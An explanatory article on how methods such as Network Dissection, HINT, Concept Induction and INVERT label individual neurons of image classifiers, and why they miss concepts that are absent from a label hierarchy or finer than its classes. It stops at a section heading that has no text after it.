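# Mapping neurons to concepts outside a label hierarchy or finer than its classes

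## What does it mean to say that a neuron stands for a concept?

Neuron labelling means describing in words what makes a single unit of a trained neural network respond. It is part of interpretability, the area of machine learning research that studies what happens inside trained networks. Much of the work concerns networks that classify photographs, where a typical label is a noun such as "dog" or "crosswalk". Many methods choose the noun from a fixed list, often a tree of categories that runs from general to specific. These methods cannot name anything missing from the list, and they do poorly on differences finer than the tree's lowest categories.

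An image classification network is a chain of layers that turns the pixels of an image into one score per class. Each layer takes in numbers and puts out new ones. A neuron (or unit) is one coordinate of a layer's output, and its activation on an image is the value at that coordinate when the network processes the image. Convolutional networks apply the same small filter at every position of the image, so their natural unit is a channel, the whole grid of values that one filter produces. Researchers either keep the grid, which shows where in the image the filter responded, or average it to a single number.

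*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) treats a neuron as a function f that gives each image a number, and a concept as a function c that gives an image 1 if it has some property and 0 if it does not. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) lets c take any value from 0 to 1, the probability that the concept is present. Under either definition, a concept does not need a name, so "darker in the upper left corner than elsewhere" is a concept just as "dog" is. In practice, though, c usually comes from human annotators, who have labelled only a tiny share of the properties that images can have.

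In the simplest sense, "this neuron stands for dogs" means that f is high where the dog function is 1 and low where it is 0.

### A label tree: WordNet over ImageNet

WordNet is a lexical database of English that groups synonyms into sets, one per meaning, and links the sets by relations such as "is a". Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, collected photographs for WordNet's nouns. Because WordNet separates words by meaning, crane the bird and crane the machine are different classes, as *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out. One path down the ImageNet tree runs from mammal through placental, carnivore, canine, dog and working dog to husky, with "animal" above mammal. A label hierarchy is a tree like this, with named categories ordered from general to specific.

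Most image classifiers in this literature train on 1,000 ImageNet classes from an annual competition. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that they chose the classes so that none is an ancestor of another. Some of the classes have children in the full tree, but the competition ignores those children, so all 1,000 are leaves of the trimmed tree. ImageNet's *browse synsets* page lists one of them as "Eskimo dog, husky".

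Each photograph in the competition's classification task carries exactly one label. Its higher-level labels follow from the hierarchy, so a husky picture also counts as canine, mammal and animal. Bykov and colleagues obtained 473 higher categories this way without any new annotation. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) uses the same method with a fixed set of 55. However, a photograph of huskies pulling a sled can carry the label for the dogs or the label for the sled, but not both.

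The WordNet tree is also uneven. The subtree under "dog" is 25 times larger than the one under "cat", so the labels can express finer distinctions among dogs than among cats. *BREEDS* (2020), a set of tests for image classifiers, rearranged the tree by hand because WordNet organizes word meanings, which do not always make good visual categories.

### The common recipe

Most labelling methods share four steps:

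1. Run a collection of images, the reference dataset, through the network and record the neuron's activation on each. (Many papers call this collection the probing dataset.)
2. Mark which of the images, or which parts of them, show each candidate concept.
3. Score how well the activations agree with each concept's marks.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest score.

Yan and colleagues write this in one line, with C for the list of candidates, or concept set:

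ĉ = arg max sim(f, c), over all c in C

The images that activate the neuron most strongly are its exemplars, and people often look at these to see whether a label seems right.

Methods differ mainly in the score they use. Intersection over union (IoU) counts a neuron as active on an image when its activation exceeds a threshold. It then divides the number of images where the neuron is active and the concept is present by the number where at least one of the two is true. The area under the curve (AUC) needs no threshold. It considers every pair of one image with the concept and one without, and measures the share of pairs in which the neuron is more active on the image with the concept. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

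*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a toy example of how the scores behave. A neuron responds to pets, and the reference dataset has six pictures of animals. The activation values below are invented, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Image | Activation | Active? | dog | cat | pet | animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.9 | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| cat | 0.6 | yes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
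| dog | 0.8 | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| bear | 0.3 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| monkey | 0.1 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| flamingo | 0.0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **IoU** | | | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
| **AUC** | | | 1 | 0.60 | 1 | undefined |

For "dog", two images show a dog and activate the neuron, and three show a dog or activate it, so IoU is 2/3. For "cat", AUC compares the one cat image with each of the other five. The neuron's activation is higher for the cat than for the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, but lower than for both dogs, so AUC is 3/5. AUC is undefined for "animal" because every image shows an animal, which leaves none to compare with.

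AUC cannot separate "dog" from "pet" here because the dogs rank highest either way. Outside this toy example too, AUC often barely drops when a label is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues took neurons with a known correct concept and deleted half of that concept's labels at random, which ought to lower the score. Averaged over their settings, IoU fell noticeably for 94% of neurons, but AUC (which they call "inverse AUC") did so for only 53%.

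Exemplars have the opposite weakness. The neuron's three strongest images all show animals, so someone who sees only those has no reason to reject "animal" as its concept.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) apply the recipe to pixels. For each channel, they choose the threshold that its activation exceeds at 0.5% of positions across the dataset. They then enlarge the grid of activations to the size of the image and compare the active region with outlines that annotators drew around objects, parts and materials. They compute the IoU from pixel counts summed over the whole dataset, and count a channel as a detector when its best IoU exceeds 0.04, which is a low bar.

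### Why a missing concept looks like a wrong label

If "pet" is removed from the list, the recipe still returns a highest-scoring candidate, "dog". The top IoU score drops to 0.67, which might raise suspicion, but the top AUC score stays at a perfect 1, so a reader using AUC would see no sign that the correct concept was missing from the list.

Real cases are similar but messier. Bau and colleagues report a channel that their method labelled "crosswalk" and a human had described as "horizontal lines". They also compared the method's labels with human descriptions more broadly. In the first layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, people could agree on a description for 57 of 96 channels. For those channels, raters accepted 82% of the human descriptions and 37% of the method's labels. In the fifth layer, where channels respond more to whole objects, the figures were 91% and 71%. Bau and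 colleagues attribute the method's poor first-layer result to having few colours and textures among its labels.

Even a vague match between a neuron and a concept can pass a check. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) tests labels on new pictures from Google Images and confirms a label if the neuron is active on at least 80% of the pictures that show the concept. One neuron with the confirmed label "snowy mountain" was active on 95% of the pictures of snowy mountains but also on 53% of the others, so it responds to something much more common than snowy mountains.

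With a cut-off such as Bau and colleagues' 0.04, a channel that scores below it gets no label. The channel may respond to nothing a person would recognise, or to something recognisable that is not on the list of concepts. Tests against chance do not show whether the right concept is missing from the list either. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of networks trained on protein sequences, repeats the scoring with random sets of positions in place of concepts to measure how high the best score can get by chance. This guards against chance matches, but it would not catch the wrong label "dog" on a neuron that responds to pets, because that match is not due to chance. Yan and colleagues' mathematical guarantee has the same limit, since it ensures only that the label is close to the best one in the concept set.

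### Four ways a concept can escape a hierarchy

Some concepts, such as "nurse", have a common name and can be seen in photographs but have no class in the label hierarchy. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), only three of the 1,000 ImageNet classes belong to the "person" branch: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. More than 100 are breeds of dog. A neuron that responds to nurses could at best get the label "person", and the evidence for that label would come from pictures of grooms, baseball players and scuba divers. Adding "nurse" as a label and collecting pictures for it is a simple but laborious fix.

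*It divides a leaf class.* Some huskies have blue eyes and some have brown. The tree ends at "husky", so a neuron that responds only to the blue-eyed ones can get no label more exact than the breed. Such a concept lies below the leaves. Adding a node is harder than for "nurse", because someone has to go back through the husky pictures and look at the eyes. There is a statistical cost too, since finer concepts are rarer. Yan and colleagues derive a bound on the sampling error of AUC:

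√( log(2/δ) / (2ρ(1−ρ)n) )

where n is the number of images, ρ the share that show the concept, and δ the accepted chance of a larger error. Take the 50,000 images that Bykov and colleagues use, and set δ to 0.05. For a concept in half the images the bound is about 0.01. For a single class, with 50 images, it is 0.19, and for half a class 0.27. This is a worst case, but the useful range of AUC runs only from 0.5 to 1.

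*A concept can cut across branches of the label tree.* Wang, Lee and Qi (2022) present *HINT*, a method that links neurons to nodes of the WordNet tree. They found that neuron 199 in one layer of an image classifier contributes to both "bird" and "car". When they ran their bird detector on pictures of cars, it picked out the wheels. The neuron may respond to a rounded outline. No node covers that, because the lowest node above both birds and cars also includes plants and furniture. Parts, colours and textures also tend to lack suitable nodes, because the tree sorts things by kind and things of different kinds can share these features. ImageNet does have some labels for colour, pattern, shape and texture, but they form a separate scheme and, according to *Linking ImageNet WordNet Synsets with Wikidata* (2018), cover only 400 categories. A flat list can include such features more easily, and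 Bau and colleagues' list has 234 parts, 47 textures and 11 colours.

A neuron may respond to a pattern that has no established word. For example, it might respond to edges with fine, hair-like detail on one side and a smooth blur on the other. A sentence can describe this pattern, but nobody drawing up a list of labels in advance would think to include it. Making the list longer does not help much, because someone has to notice the pattern before anyone can name it.

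A concept can escape in more than one way at once. Blue eyes divide the huskies, but Siamese cats have them too.

### One neuron, several concepts

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, rather than the single concept assumed so far. Oikarinen and colleagues describe the usual model of such a neuron as an OR, where the neuron is active if the image shows, for example, a bird or a wheel. A label that names only one of these concepts is then too narrow, just as "dog" is too narrow for a neuron that responds to pets.

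This makes neuron 199 harder to interpret. It may respond to a rounded outline, a single concept that cuts across branches of the label hierarchy, or it may respond separately to birds and to wheels, which would make it polysemantic. Both interpretations predict the same scores for "bird" and "car", so one would need pictures of rounded things that are neither birds nor wheels to tell them apart.

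The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. This is possible if each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activation across many neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons can be drawn as a plane, and three concepts as arrows in it pointing 120 degrees apart. The arrows are easy to tell apart as long as the concepts seldom occur together, but there are too few neurons for each concept to have its own, so at least one neuron helps represent several concepts. If superposition is common, single neurons are often the wrong thing to label. This possibility motivates sparse autoencoders, which try to recover the underlying directions.

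### Matching, containing and using

"The network knows about dogs" can mean three different things, and the evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another.

The narrowest claim is that a *neuron correlates with the concept*. IoU and AUC measure this and nothing else.

A *layer contains the concept* if you can calculate from all its activations together whether the concept is present, even if no single neuron matches it. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 channels in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, so that each new channel was a weighted mixture of all the old ones. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the network can classify exactly as well as before, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching channel fell by 80%. Failing to find a neuron for a concept is therefore weak evidence that the layer lacks it.

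The strongest claim is that the *network uses the concept*, meaning that its output would change if the concept did. Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, describe an artificial dataset in which all vertical lines are red and all horizontal lines green. A network can learn to tell the lines apart by orientation alone, and a popular score of a concept's importance will still rate colour highly, because in these pictures colour and orientation always go together. The remedy is to intervene: make versions of the images that differ only in colour and compare the outputs. In symbols, the effect of concept c is

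E[ f(x) | do(c = 1) ] − E[ f(x) | do(c = 0) ]

where f is now the network's output and "do" means that the experimenter sets the concept and leaves everything else alone. A network that goes by orientation would show an effect near zero for colour, however well some neuron inside it tracks red.

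## How do methods built on a label hierarchy work, and where do they stop?

HINT, which links neurons to the WordNet tree, scores every pair of a neuron and a tree node. The score measures how much the neuron helps to detect that node's concept in the layer. HINT needs only a trained classifier, its labelled photographs and the tree, so nobody has to outline objects by hand.

### How HINT scores a neuron

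HINT starts by finding where in a layer the evidence for a concept sits. Take a photograph labelled with class k. The network gives it a score F_k for that class, and calculus tells how much F_k would change if any one activation in the layer changed slightly. These rates of change are called saliency. One version averages them over N copies of the photograph with random noise added:

s = (1/N) Σ ∂F_k(x′) / ∂z′, where x′ = x + noise

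Here z′ stands for the layer's activations on the noisy copy x′. Most saliency methods carry this calculation back to the pixels, but Wang and colleagues stop it at the hidden layer, which gives one number per neuron at each position of the grid. At each position, they take the square root of the sum of the squares of these numbers, then rescale the grid to run from 0 to 1. Positions at 0.5 or above are the "responsible regions" for the concept, and the rest are background.

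The next step is a classifier for each concept e. Its input r is the list of activations at one position, with one entry per neuron:

L_e(r) = σ(α · r)

The classifier sums the activations, weighted by α, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights so that L_e is high at positions responsible for e and low at positions that are background or responsible for other concepts.

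HINT measures each neuron's importance using Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a team's payoff among its members. Each member's share is the average amount it adds to the possible teams made up of the others. A neuron's weight is a less reliable measure because, when two neurons carry the same signal, the classifier may put all the weight on one of them, making the other look useless.

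If neurons A and B carry the same signal, adding either one might raise the classifier's output at a mammal position from 0.5 to 0.9, and adding the other would then change nothing. Each neuron's share is the average of its effect when added first, 0.4, and when added second, 0, which is 0.2.

A layer with hundreds of neurons has far too many possible teams to try, so HINT samples M of them at random. For each sampled set S, it scrambles the activations of all neurons outside the set and retrains the classifier, once with neuron d in the set and once without. The score is

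φ(d, e) = Σ_r | Σ_i ( L_e^(S_i ∪ d)(r) − L_e^(S_i)(r) ) | / (M · R)

where i runs over the M samples and r over all R positions in the collection.

The scores form a matrix with a row for each neuron and a column for each concept. Sorting a column gives the neurons that contribute most to one concept, and sorting a row gives the concepts that one neuron contributes to. No natural cut-off separates the neurons that matter from the rest. For example, 711 of the 768 neurons in one layer of the classifier Inception v3 score above zero for "animal". Wang and colleagues keep the ten highest-scoring neurons for each concept.

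A high φ means that the neuron is useful to the classifier, but not necessarily that it is active on the concept. A neuron whose activation reliably drops on cars also helps the classifier detect them, through a negative weight.

### What HINT found

Wang and colleagues published these results in 2022, using image classifiers that were already several years old. In a late layer of VGG-19, neuron 445 has the highest score for "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and it also contributes to "canine". The network was trained only on the 1,000 leaf classes, which include none of these categories.

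The four scores are not independent, however, because every carnivore photograph is also a mammal, vertebrate and animal photograph. A neuron that helps with carnivores will therefore tend to score well on the broader classes too. Neuron 445 also contributes to "bird", which hints at something broader than carnivores, but the scores alone are not enough to determine which level of the tree describes it best.

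The classifiers also show where in the network a category becomes easy to detect. Wang and colleagues measured this with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. For "mammal", F1 was 0.04 at an early layer of VGG-19, then 0.11, 0.46 and 0.66 at successively later layers, and about 0.8 at the layer that holds neuron 445. This is evidence that the later layers contain the concept, but it provides little evidence about any single neuron.

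To test the neuron scores, Wang and colleagues used the highest-scoring neurons to locate birds in CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 kinds of bird. They trained an "animal" classifier on only the top 10%, 20%, 40% or 80% of a layer's neurons and drew a box around the region it picked out. They counted a box as correct if its IoU with the true box was above 0.5. For comparison, they repeated the test with randomly chosen neurons.

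| Share of neurons used | VGG-16: top / random | ResNet-50: top / random | Inception v3: top / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66.6% / 56.2% | 60.2% / 4.7% | 49.0% / 14.2% |
| 20% | 65.2% / 58.4% | 67.1% / 35.9% | 55.8% / 34.2% |
| 40% | 61.3% / 60.5% | 77.3% / 68.6% | 52.8% / 48.1% |
| 80% | 64.8% / 61.5% | 80.2% / 76.5% | 56.2% / 53.0% |
| Best competing method | 69.3% | 73.7% | 70.7% |

HINT's results are respectable, given that the competing methods were built for locating objects and had extra training on the bird photographs, while HINT had none. The comparison with random neurons matters more for neuron labelling. In ResNet-50, the top tenth of neurons locates 60.2% of the birds and a random tenth only 4.7%, so the scores clearly pick out useful neurons. In VGG-16, a random tenth locates 56.2%, and choosing by score adds only about ten points. The test also covers only one broad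 concept, "animal", and does not distinguish between the 200 kinds of bird.

### Why HINT stops at the edges of the tree

Wang and colleagues state that HINT cannot handle a concept that is missing from the hierarchy and is not effective for concepts finer than the classification categories. Both limits follow from the algorithm's first step, finding the responsible regions, which requires photographs labelled with the concept and a network output from which to compute saliency.

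The categories above the leaves seem to lack outputs, since VGG-19 has one for "husky" but none for "mammal". Wang and colleagues explain in their supplement that they take saliency from the output for the photograph's own class, as long as that class is the concept or one of its subcategories. For "mammal", they therefore use the regions of a husky photograph that raise the "husky" score and the regions of a Persian cat photograph that raise the "Persian cat" score. Every category above the leaves gets its labels and outputs this way with no extra work.

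The rule only works upwards, from classes to broader concepts. The dataset has no label for blue-eyed huskies, and the only relevant output is "husky". If someone sorted the husky photographs by eye colour, saliency would still mark whatever makes the dog look like a husky, such as its ears and muzzle, which look the same in both groups. The classifier would then have to tell the groups apart from positions that are mostly alike. One could drop the saliency step and train directly on the hand-sorted photographs, but that would make HINT's classifier an ordinary probe.

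Wheels pose a similar problem. Several vehicle classes have them, but the saliency map for the car score may also cover the bonnet and windows, and no label separates the wheels from the rest of the vehicle.

Wang and colleagues came across unnamed concepts of this kind in their experiments. In one, they made tiny changes to 300 photographs of things other than birds so that VGG-19 classified them as birds, a technique called an adversarial attack. They then ran their bird classifier on the altered photographs to see which regions now counted as bird. In a photograph of a coffee mug, where most shapes are round, the classifier marked the only pointed one. They looked through the rest and judged that most of the regions contained pointed shapes.

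In a follow-up test, a new classifier trained on those regions located real birds in 64.3% of photographs, against 70.1% for the ordinary bird classifier, so the regions do share features with real birds. But the word "pointed" came from people looking at pictures. HINT could only return "bird", and the test would have given the same result if the shared feature were something other than pointedness.

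Neuron 199 scores highly for both "bird" and "car". The bird classifier's response to car wheels suggested that this neuron might respond to rounded outlines. However, Wang and colleagues also mapped the neuron's own activity, and they describe it as activating on the heads of birds and "deactivating" on the wheels of cars. If that is right, the neuron helps to detect cars by becoming less active, and it probably doesn't respond to rounded outlines. The bird classifier's response to wheels would then have to come from other neurons. The label tree has no node for whatever bird heads have and wheels lack, so HINT reports the labels "bird" and "car" without explaining why the neuron scores highly for both.

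### Searching two million classes

One remedy is a bigger hierarchy. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, used one with about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia. Their method, Concept Induction, starts from the neuron's own activations, so it does not need a network output for the concept, which is one of HINT's two requirements.

They trained a network to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms, kitchens and streets, using photographs from the ADE20K collection, in which annotators have named the objects. They then recorded the activations of 64 neurons near the end of the network on 1,370 images. For each neuron, the positive set P contains the images that activate it to at least 80% of its highest value, the negative set N contains those at 20% or below, and the images in between are left out.

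A program called ECII then looks for a description E that fits the positive images and not the negative ones. It works by logical deduction from a knowledge base K, which contains the class hierarchy and facts such as "this image contains a door". An image fits E if K implies that it does. A description may be a single class or several joined by "and", such as "footboard and chain". Since a perfect description seldom exists, ECII ranks the candidates by coverage:

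coverage(E) = ( number of images in P that fit E + number of images in N that do not ) / number of images in P and N together

People can check every step of this deduction, which Dalal and colleagues consider a main advantage over using one neural network to explain another.

Coverage is a weak guide to whether a label is right, because the negative images usually far outnumber the positive ones. With 5 positive and 995 negative images, a description that fits no image at all would have a coverage of 0.995. Fourteen of the 64 neurons never activated, and the best labels for the other 50 all had coverage between 0.961 and 1. One of these labels, "paper towels, jar", had a coverage of 0.999, but when Dalal and colleagues collected new pictures of paper towels and jars, none activated the neuron.

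For this reason they treat ECII's output as a hypothesis and check it on new pictures from Google Images, using the 80% rule described earlier. For example, neuron 1 got the label "cross walk", and 165 of 186 new crosswalk pictures (89%) activated it. So did 29% of the pictures found with other labels, some of which showed roads and fire hydrants.

In total, 20 neurons passed, with 19 distinct labels between them. Dalal and colleagues then tested the 20 on held-out pictures using the Mann–Whitney U test, which in effect checks whether a neuron's AUC for its label is higher than chance would explain. Nineteen passed this test, and the one that failed was labeled "building".

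Dalal and colleagues ran the same checks on two alternatives. For CLIP-Dissect, which matches neurons to words without using image annotations, the checks confirmed 8 neurons with 5 distinct labels. For the language model GPT-4, which worked from the names of the objects in the images, they confirmed 27 neurons with 14 distinct labels. Dalal and colleagues rank Concept Induction first because it produced the most distinct labels, but GPT-4 labelled more neurons successfully. GPT-4's labels were broader, and several, such as "kitchen" and "bathroom", were the network's training classes. *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of the work, reports that human raters found GPT-4's concepts easier to understand than ECII's, and concepts written by people easier still.

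*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* repeated the procedure with a different network and a different image collection, SUN2012. Of 64 neurons, 32 had their labels confirmed, and 29 of those also passed the significance test. The method therefore transfers, but the labels are less varied than the size of the hierarchy would suggest. Six of the 32 neurons share the label "snowy mountain", which was one of the ten scene types the network was trained to recognise. Another confirmed label, "broccoli, cheese", is unlikely to describe what its neuron detects, because the network classifies scenes such as rooms, streets and mountains, and 39% of the pictures found with other labels also activated the neuron. The neuron may respond to something that pictures of broccoli and cheese share with pictures of kitchens or dining tables.

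### How precise are the confirmed labels?

The confirmation rule ignores how often a neuron is active when its concept is absent. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) measured this for the ADE20K network in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*. Neuron 43 has the confirmed label "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a motorway. It was active on 96% of pictures of central reservations and on 85% of pictures without one. The 85% drops to 20% when only activations above 40% of the neuron's highest value are counted, and to 3% when the threshold is 60%. They don't report how the 96% changes at these thresholds, so it is unclear how many central reservations would be missed.

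Requiring several neurons to be active together also helps. Neurons 22, 54 and 63 all had "skyscraper" among their labels, and neuron 26 had "skyscraper, river".

| Neurons that must all be active | Skyscraper pictures, any activation | Other pictures, any activation | Other pictures, above 20% of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% | 21.9% |
| 22, 54 | 97.2% | 47.4% | 7.9% |
| 22, 54, 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% |
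| 22, 26, 54, 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% | 0.9% |

The four neurons together detect skyscrapers far better than any one of them does. This fits the idea that a layer spreads a concept over several neurons, and also means "skyscraper" is a poor description of neuron 22 alone.

Dalal and colleagues call the share of pictures without a neuron's concept that still activate it the neuron's error margin, and they interpret it too generously. Neuron 62 exceeds 20% of its maximum activation on 12.4% of pictures without a buffet. They conclude that when the neuron reaches this level, "buffet" is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. But the share of wrong detections also depends on how common buffets are. If 10 of 1,000 pictures show a buffet, about 120 of the other 990 would activate the neuron. Even if all ten buffet pictures activated it too, more than nine in ten detections would be wrong.

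The margins also carry over unevenly to other pictures. Dalal and colleagues checked 33 concepts at four thresholds on ADE20K photographs. In 72 of the 132 comparisons, their test indicated a lower error rate than on Google Images. But some rates rose. For crosswalks at the 40% threshold, the rate went from 1.5% to 9.8%, and for buffets at the 20% threshold it doubled to 25.8%.

### What a bigger hierarchy can and cannot add

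Concept Induction, like HINT, still needs images that someone has labelled. It links an image to the Wikipedia hierarchy only through the objects that annotators named in it. The software matches each name to a class with exactly the same spelling and ignores the scene type and the objects' outlines. SUN2012 has annotations for just over 3,800 kinds of object, so the software can match at most about 3,800 of the hierarchy's 2 million classes directly. The method can also use the broader classes above these, but it can't use any others because no image would fit them.

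As a result, if two images have the same list of annotated objects, every class in the hierarchy fits both or neither. No description built from these classes can separate the two images, however many classes it uses.

A bigger hierarchy does help with concepts that combine existing labels, and these could include some that cut across the branches of WordNet. If the images have labels for dogs and cats but the tree has no node for pets, adding "pet" above both makes it a candidate in Concept Induction for a neuron that responds to pets. HINT would benefit in the same way, since every dog or cat photograph already has a class and an output.

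Adding classes to the hierarchy does not help with concepts finer than the annotators' labels. If the annotators wrote only "dog", no image could be assigned to a new "blue-eyed husky" class. A class for pointed shapes would also be empty, because nobody listed such shapes as objects in the photographs. The knowledge base could hold richer facts about each image, such as the colour of a dog's eyes, but someone would have to record them first.

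Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on annotated images, and present this as a trade-off against CLIP-Dissect, which can use any images. Even ADE20K, which has unusually detailed annotations, was too incomplete for checking the labels in their error-margin study, so they paid online workers to recheck 1,050 of its images and add missing objects.

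## How far can combinations of existing labels reach?

Network Dissection, the method of Bau and colleagues, gives each channel only its highest-scoring label, even when several labels pass the 0.04 cut-off. A single label is often too narrow. In a network trained to recognise scenes, the best single label for channel 106 is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, although the channel responds to many kinds of sports field. The label list also contains pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields, and joining these with "or" gives a better description of the channel. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection to search for such combinations.

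### Searching for a formula

Mu and Andreas combine labels into formulas with AND, OR and NOT. Each label is 1 or 0 at every pixel, so each formula is too, and its IoU with a neuron's active region can be computed as it is for a single label. The difficulty is that about 1,200 labels, with three ways of attaching each additional one, give roughly 15 billion formulas of up to three labels.

They therefore use beam search, which follows up only the most promising candidates:

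1. Score every single label and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of the ten with every other label, using each operator, and score the results.
3. Keep the ten best of these and repeat until the formulas reach the maximum length.

The label "water" has an IoU of 0.14 with channel 483. Expanding it to "water OR river" raises the IoU to 0.15, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" raises it to 0.16.

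Mu and Andreas ran the search on all 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, with 1,105 labels. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with up to ten, and longer formulas added little. Channel 106's IoU rose from 0.05 with one label to 0.12 with three and 0.17 with ten. Its ten-label formula joins eight kinds of sports ground and excludes football fields and railings.

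These scores are still low, partly because a channel counts as active at only 0.5% of positions. Even a channel that activates on every sports field will score poorly if its active region covers only a small part of each.

### What AND and OR add

Combining labels with AND can describe something finer than a class. "Cat AND white" is narrower than "cat", and it can be used with Network Dissection's dataset, Broden, because every pixel there has a colour label as well as any object and part labels. But the formula picks out white pixels on cats, including the white paws of a black cat. A formula for white cats would need a label for the colour of the whole animal.

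OR can join distant branches of a hierarchy. "Bird OR car" covers exactly those two categories, which no single WordNet node does.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 channels by hand and judged that 88 of them (69%) had learned a meaningful combination. The other 31% were polysemantic. The 88 fall into three groups:

- In 50, the labels have related meanings, such as several kinds of tower.
- In 28, the labels look alike but have unrelated meanings. One formula is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which Mu and Andreas interpret as a detector of vertical rails.
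- In 10, the formula narrows a label with AND NOT, as with water that is not blue.

Broden has no label for vertical rails. The formula lists three things that have them, and taken literally, it predicts that the channel will not respond to the bars of a cage. People came up with the words "vertical rails" by looking at the pictures, as they did with "pointed" in the HINT experiments.

### Formulas without masks

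INVERT, the method of Bykov and colleagues, needs only labels for whole images, which avoids the labor of outlining objects pixel by pixel. It runs a similar beam search but scores each formula by AUC, and it is faster because it combines one value per image instead of a whole mask.

Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT on output neurons, whose correct labels are known because each represents a training class. INVERT found the right class for 73% to 87% of neurons on three ImageNet classifiers, against 19% to 20% for Network Dissection. This comparison favours INVERT, since an output neuron has no grid of activations to compare with a mask, and the masks were only rectangles around the objects. The methods were much closer on two networks that classify individual pixels, with 98.8% against 95.1% on one and a tie at 95.2% on the other.

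AUC tends to be highest for a single narrow class. To get broader labels, INVERT lets the user set a minimum share of images that a formula must cover. Raising this minimum gave three different formulas for the same neuron, number 88 in a late layer of ResNet-18:

| Formula | Share of images covered | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.96 |
| recreational vehicle OR truck, AND NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.92 |
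| public transport OR motor vehicle, AND NOT car | 1.6% | 0.82 |

The neuron clearly has something to do with large vehicles, but how broad its label is depends on the user's setting.

INVERT also reports a p-value from the Mann–Whitney U test, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the neuron's activations were unrelated to the concept. One deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's labels for the same neuron all had p-values below 0.005.

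A label can be statistically significant and still be wrong, as happened when INVERT labelled neuron 154 of ResNet-18 "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues knew from earlier work that ImageNet classifiers respond to Chinese watermarks, so they added 50 pictures with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, and labelled both groups. The best label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The neuron also has one of the three strongest connections to the "carton" output, so the network probably uses Chinese text as a shortcut for recognising cartons, which the chameleon label would have hidden.

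### Weaker activations

Mu and Andreas, like Bau and colleagues, look only at the top 0.5% of a channel's activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divide all non-zero activations into five ranges and search for a three-label formula for each range.

Some neurons respond to related things across their whole activation range. Neuron 455, for example, responds to streets, and the settings become more specific as its activation rises. But neuron 368 responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different activation ranges. La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of 128 neurons to be polysemantic over the full range, though they caution that this judgement is subjective.

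In ResNet-18, 93% of the formulas for the weakest activation range were lists of colours or very general concepts, such as "black OR blue OR grey". When La Rosa and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks, every range got labels of this kind, so they treat such labels as the default result for random activations.

These nearly meaningless formulas have the highest scores. Mean IoU was 0.27 in the weakest range and 0.09 in the strongest. The reason is size. If two unrelated regions cover shares a and b of all pixels, their expected overlap gives

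IoU ≈ ab / (a + b − ab)

Two unrelated regions have an IoU of about 0.33 if each covers half the pixels, but only about 0.0025 if each covers 0.5%. An IoU of 0.09 between small regions can therefore be much stronger evidence that they are related than an IoU of 0.27 between large ones.

### Does beam search miss better formulas?

Beam search can miss the best formula by discarding its first part too early. For one neuron, it found "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036, but "(white AND table) OR sink" scores 0.040. To reach the second formula, the search would have had to keep "white AND table" at the two-label stage.

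*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) gives an algorithm that always finds the formula with the highest IoU. For each partial formula, it calculates upper and lower bounds on the IoU that extensions of that formula can reach. It drops any partial formula whose upper bound is below another's lower bound. With Broden's labels, this took about 96 minutes per neuron, roughly as long as the paper's run of ordinary beam search.

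Beam search returned a different formula from the optimal one for 9% of neurons in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. The loss in score was small. Among the ResNet-18 neurons where the formulas differed, mean IoU was 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with the optimal formulas, so poor searching does not explain why three-label formulas score so low.

The guarantee covers only formulas built by adding one label at a time, so it doesn't cover "(dog AND brown) OR (cat AND white)", which joins two pairs of labels.

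### Why no formula can split a cell

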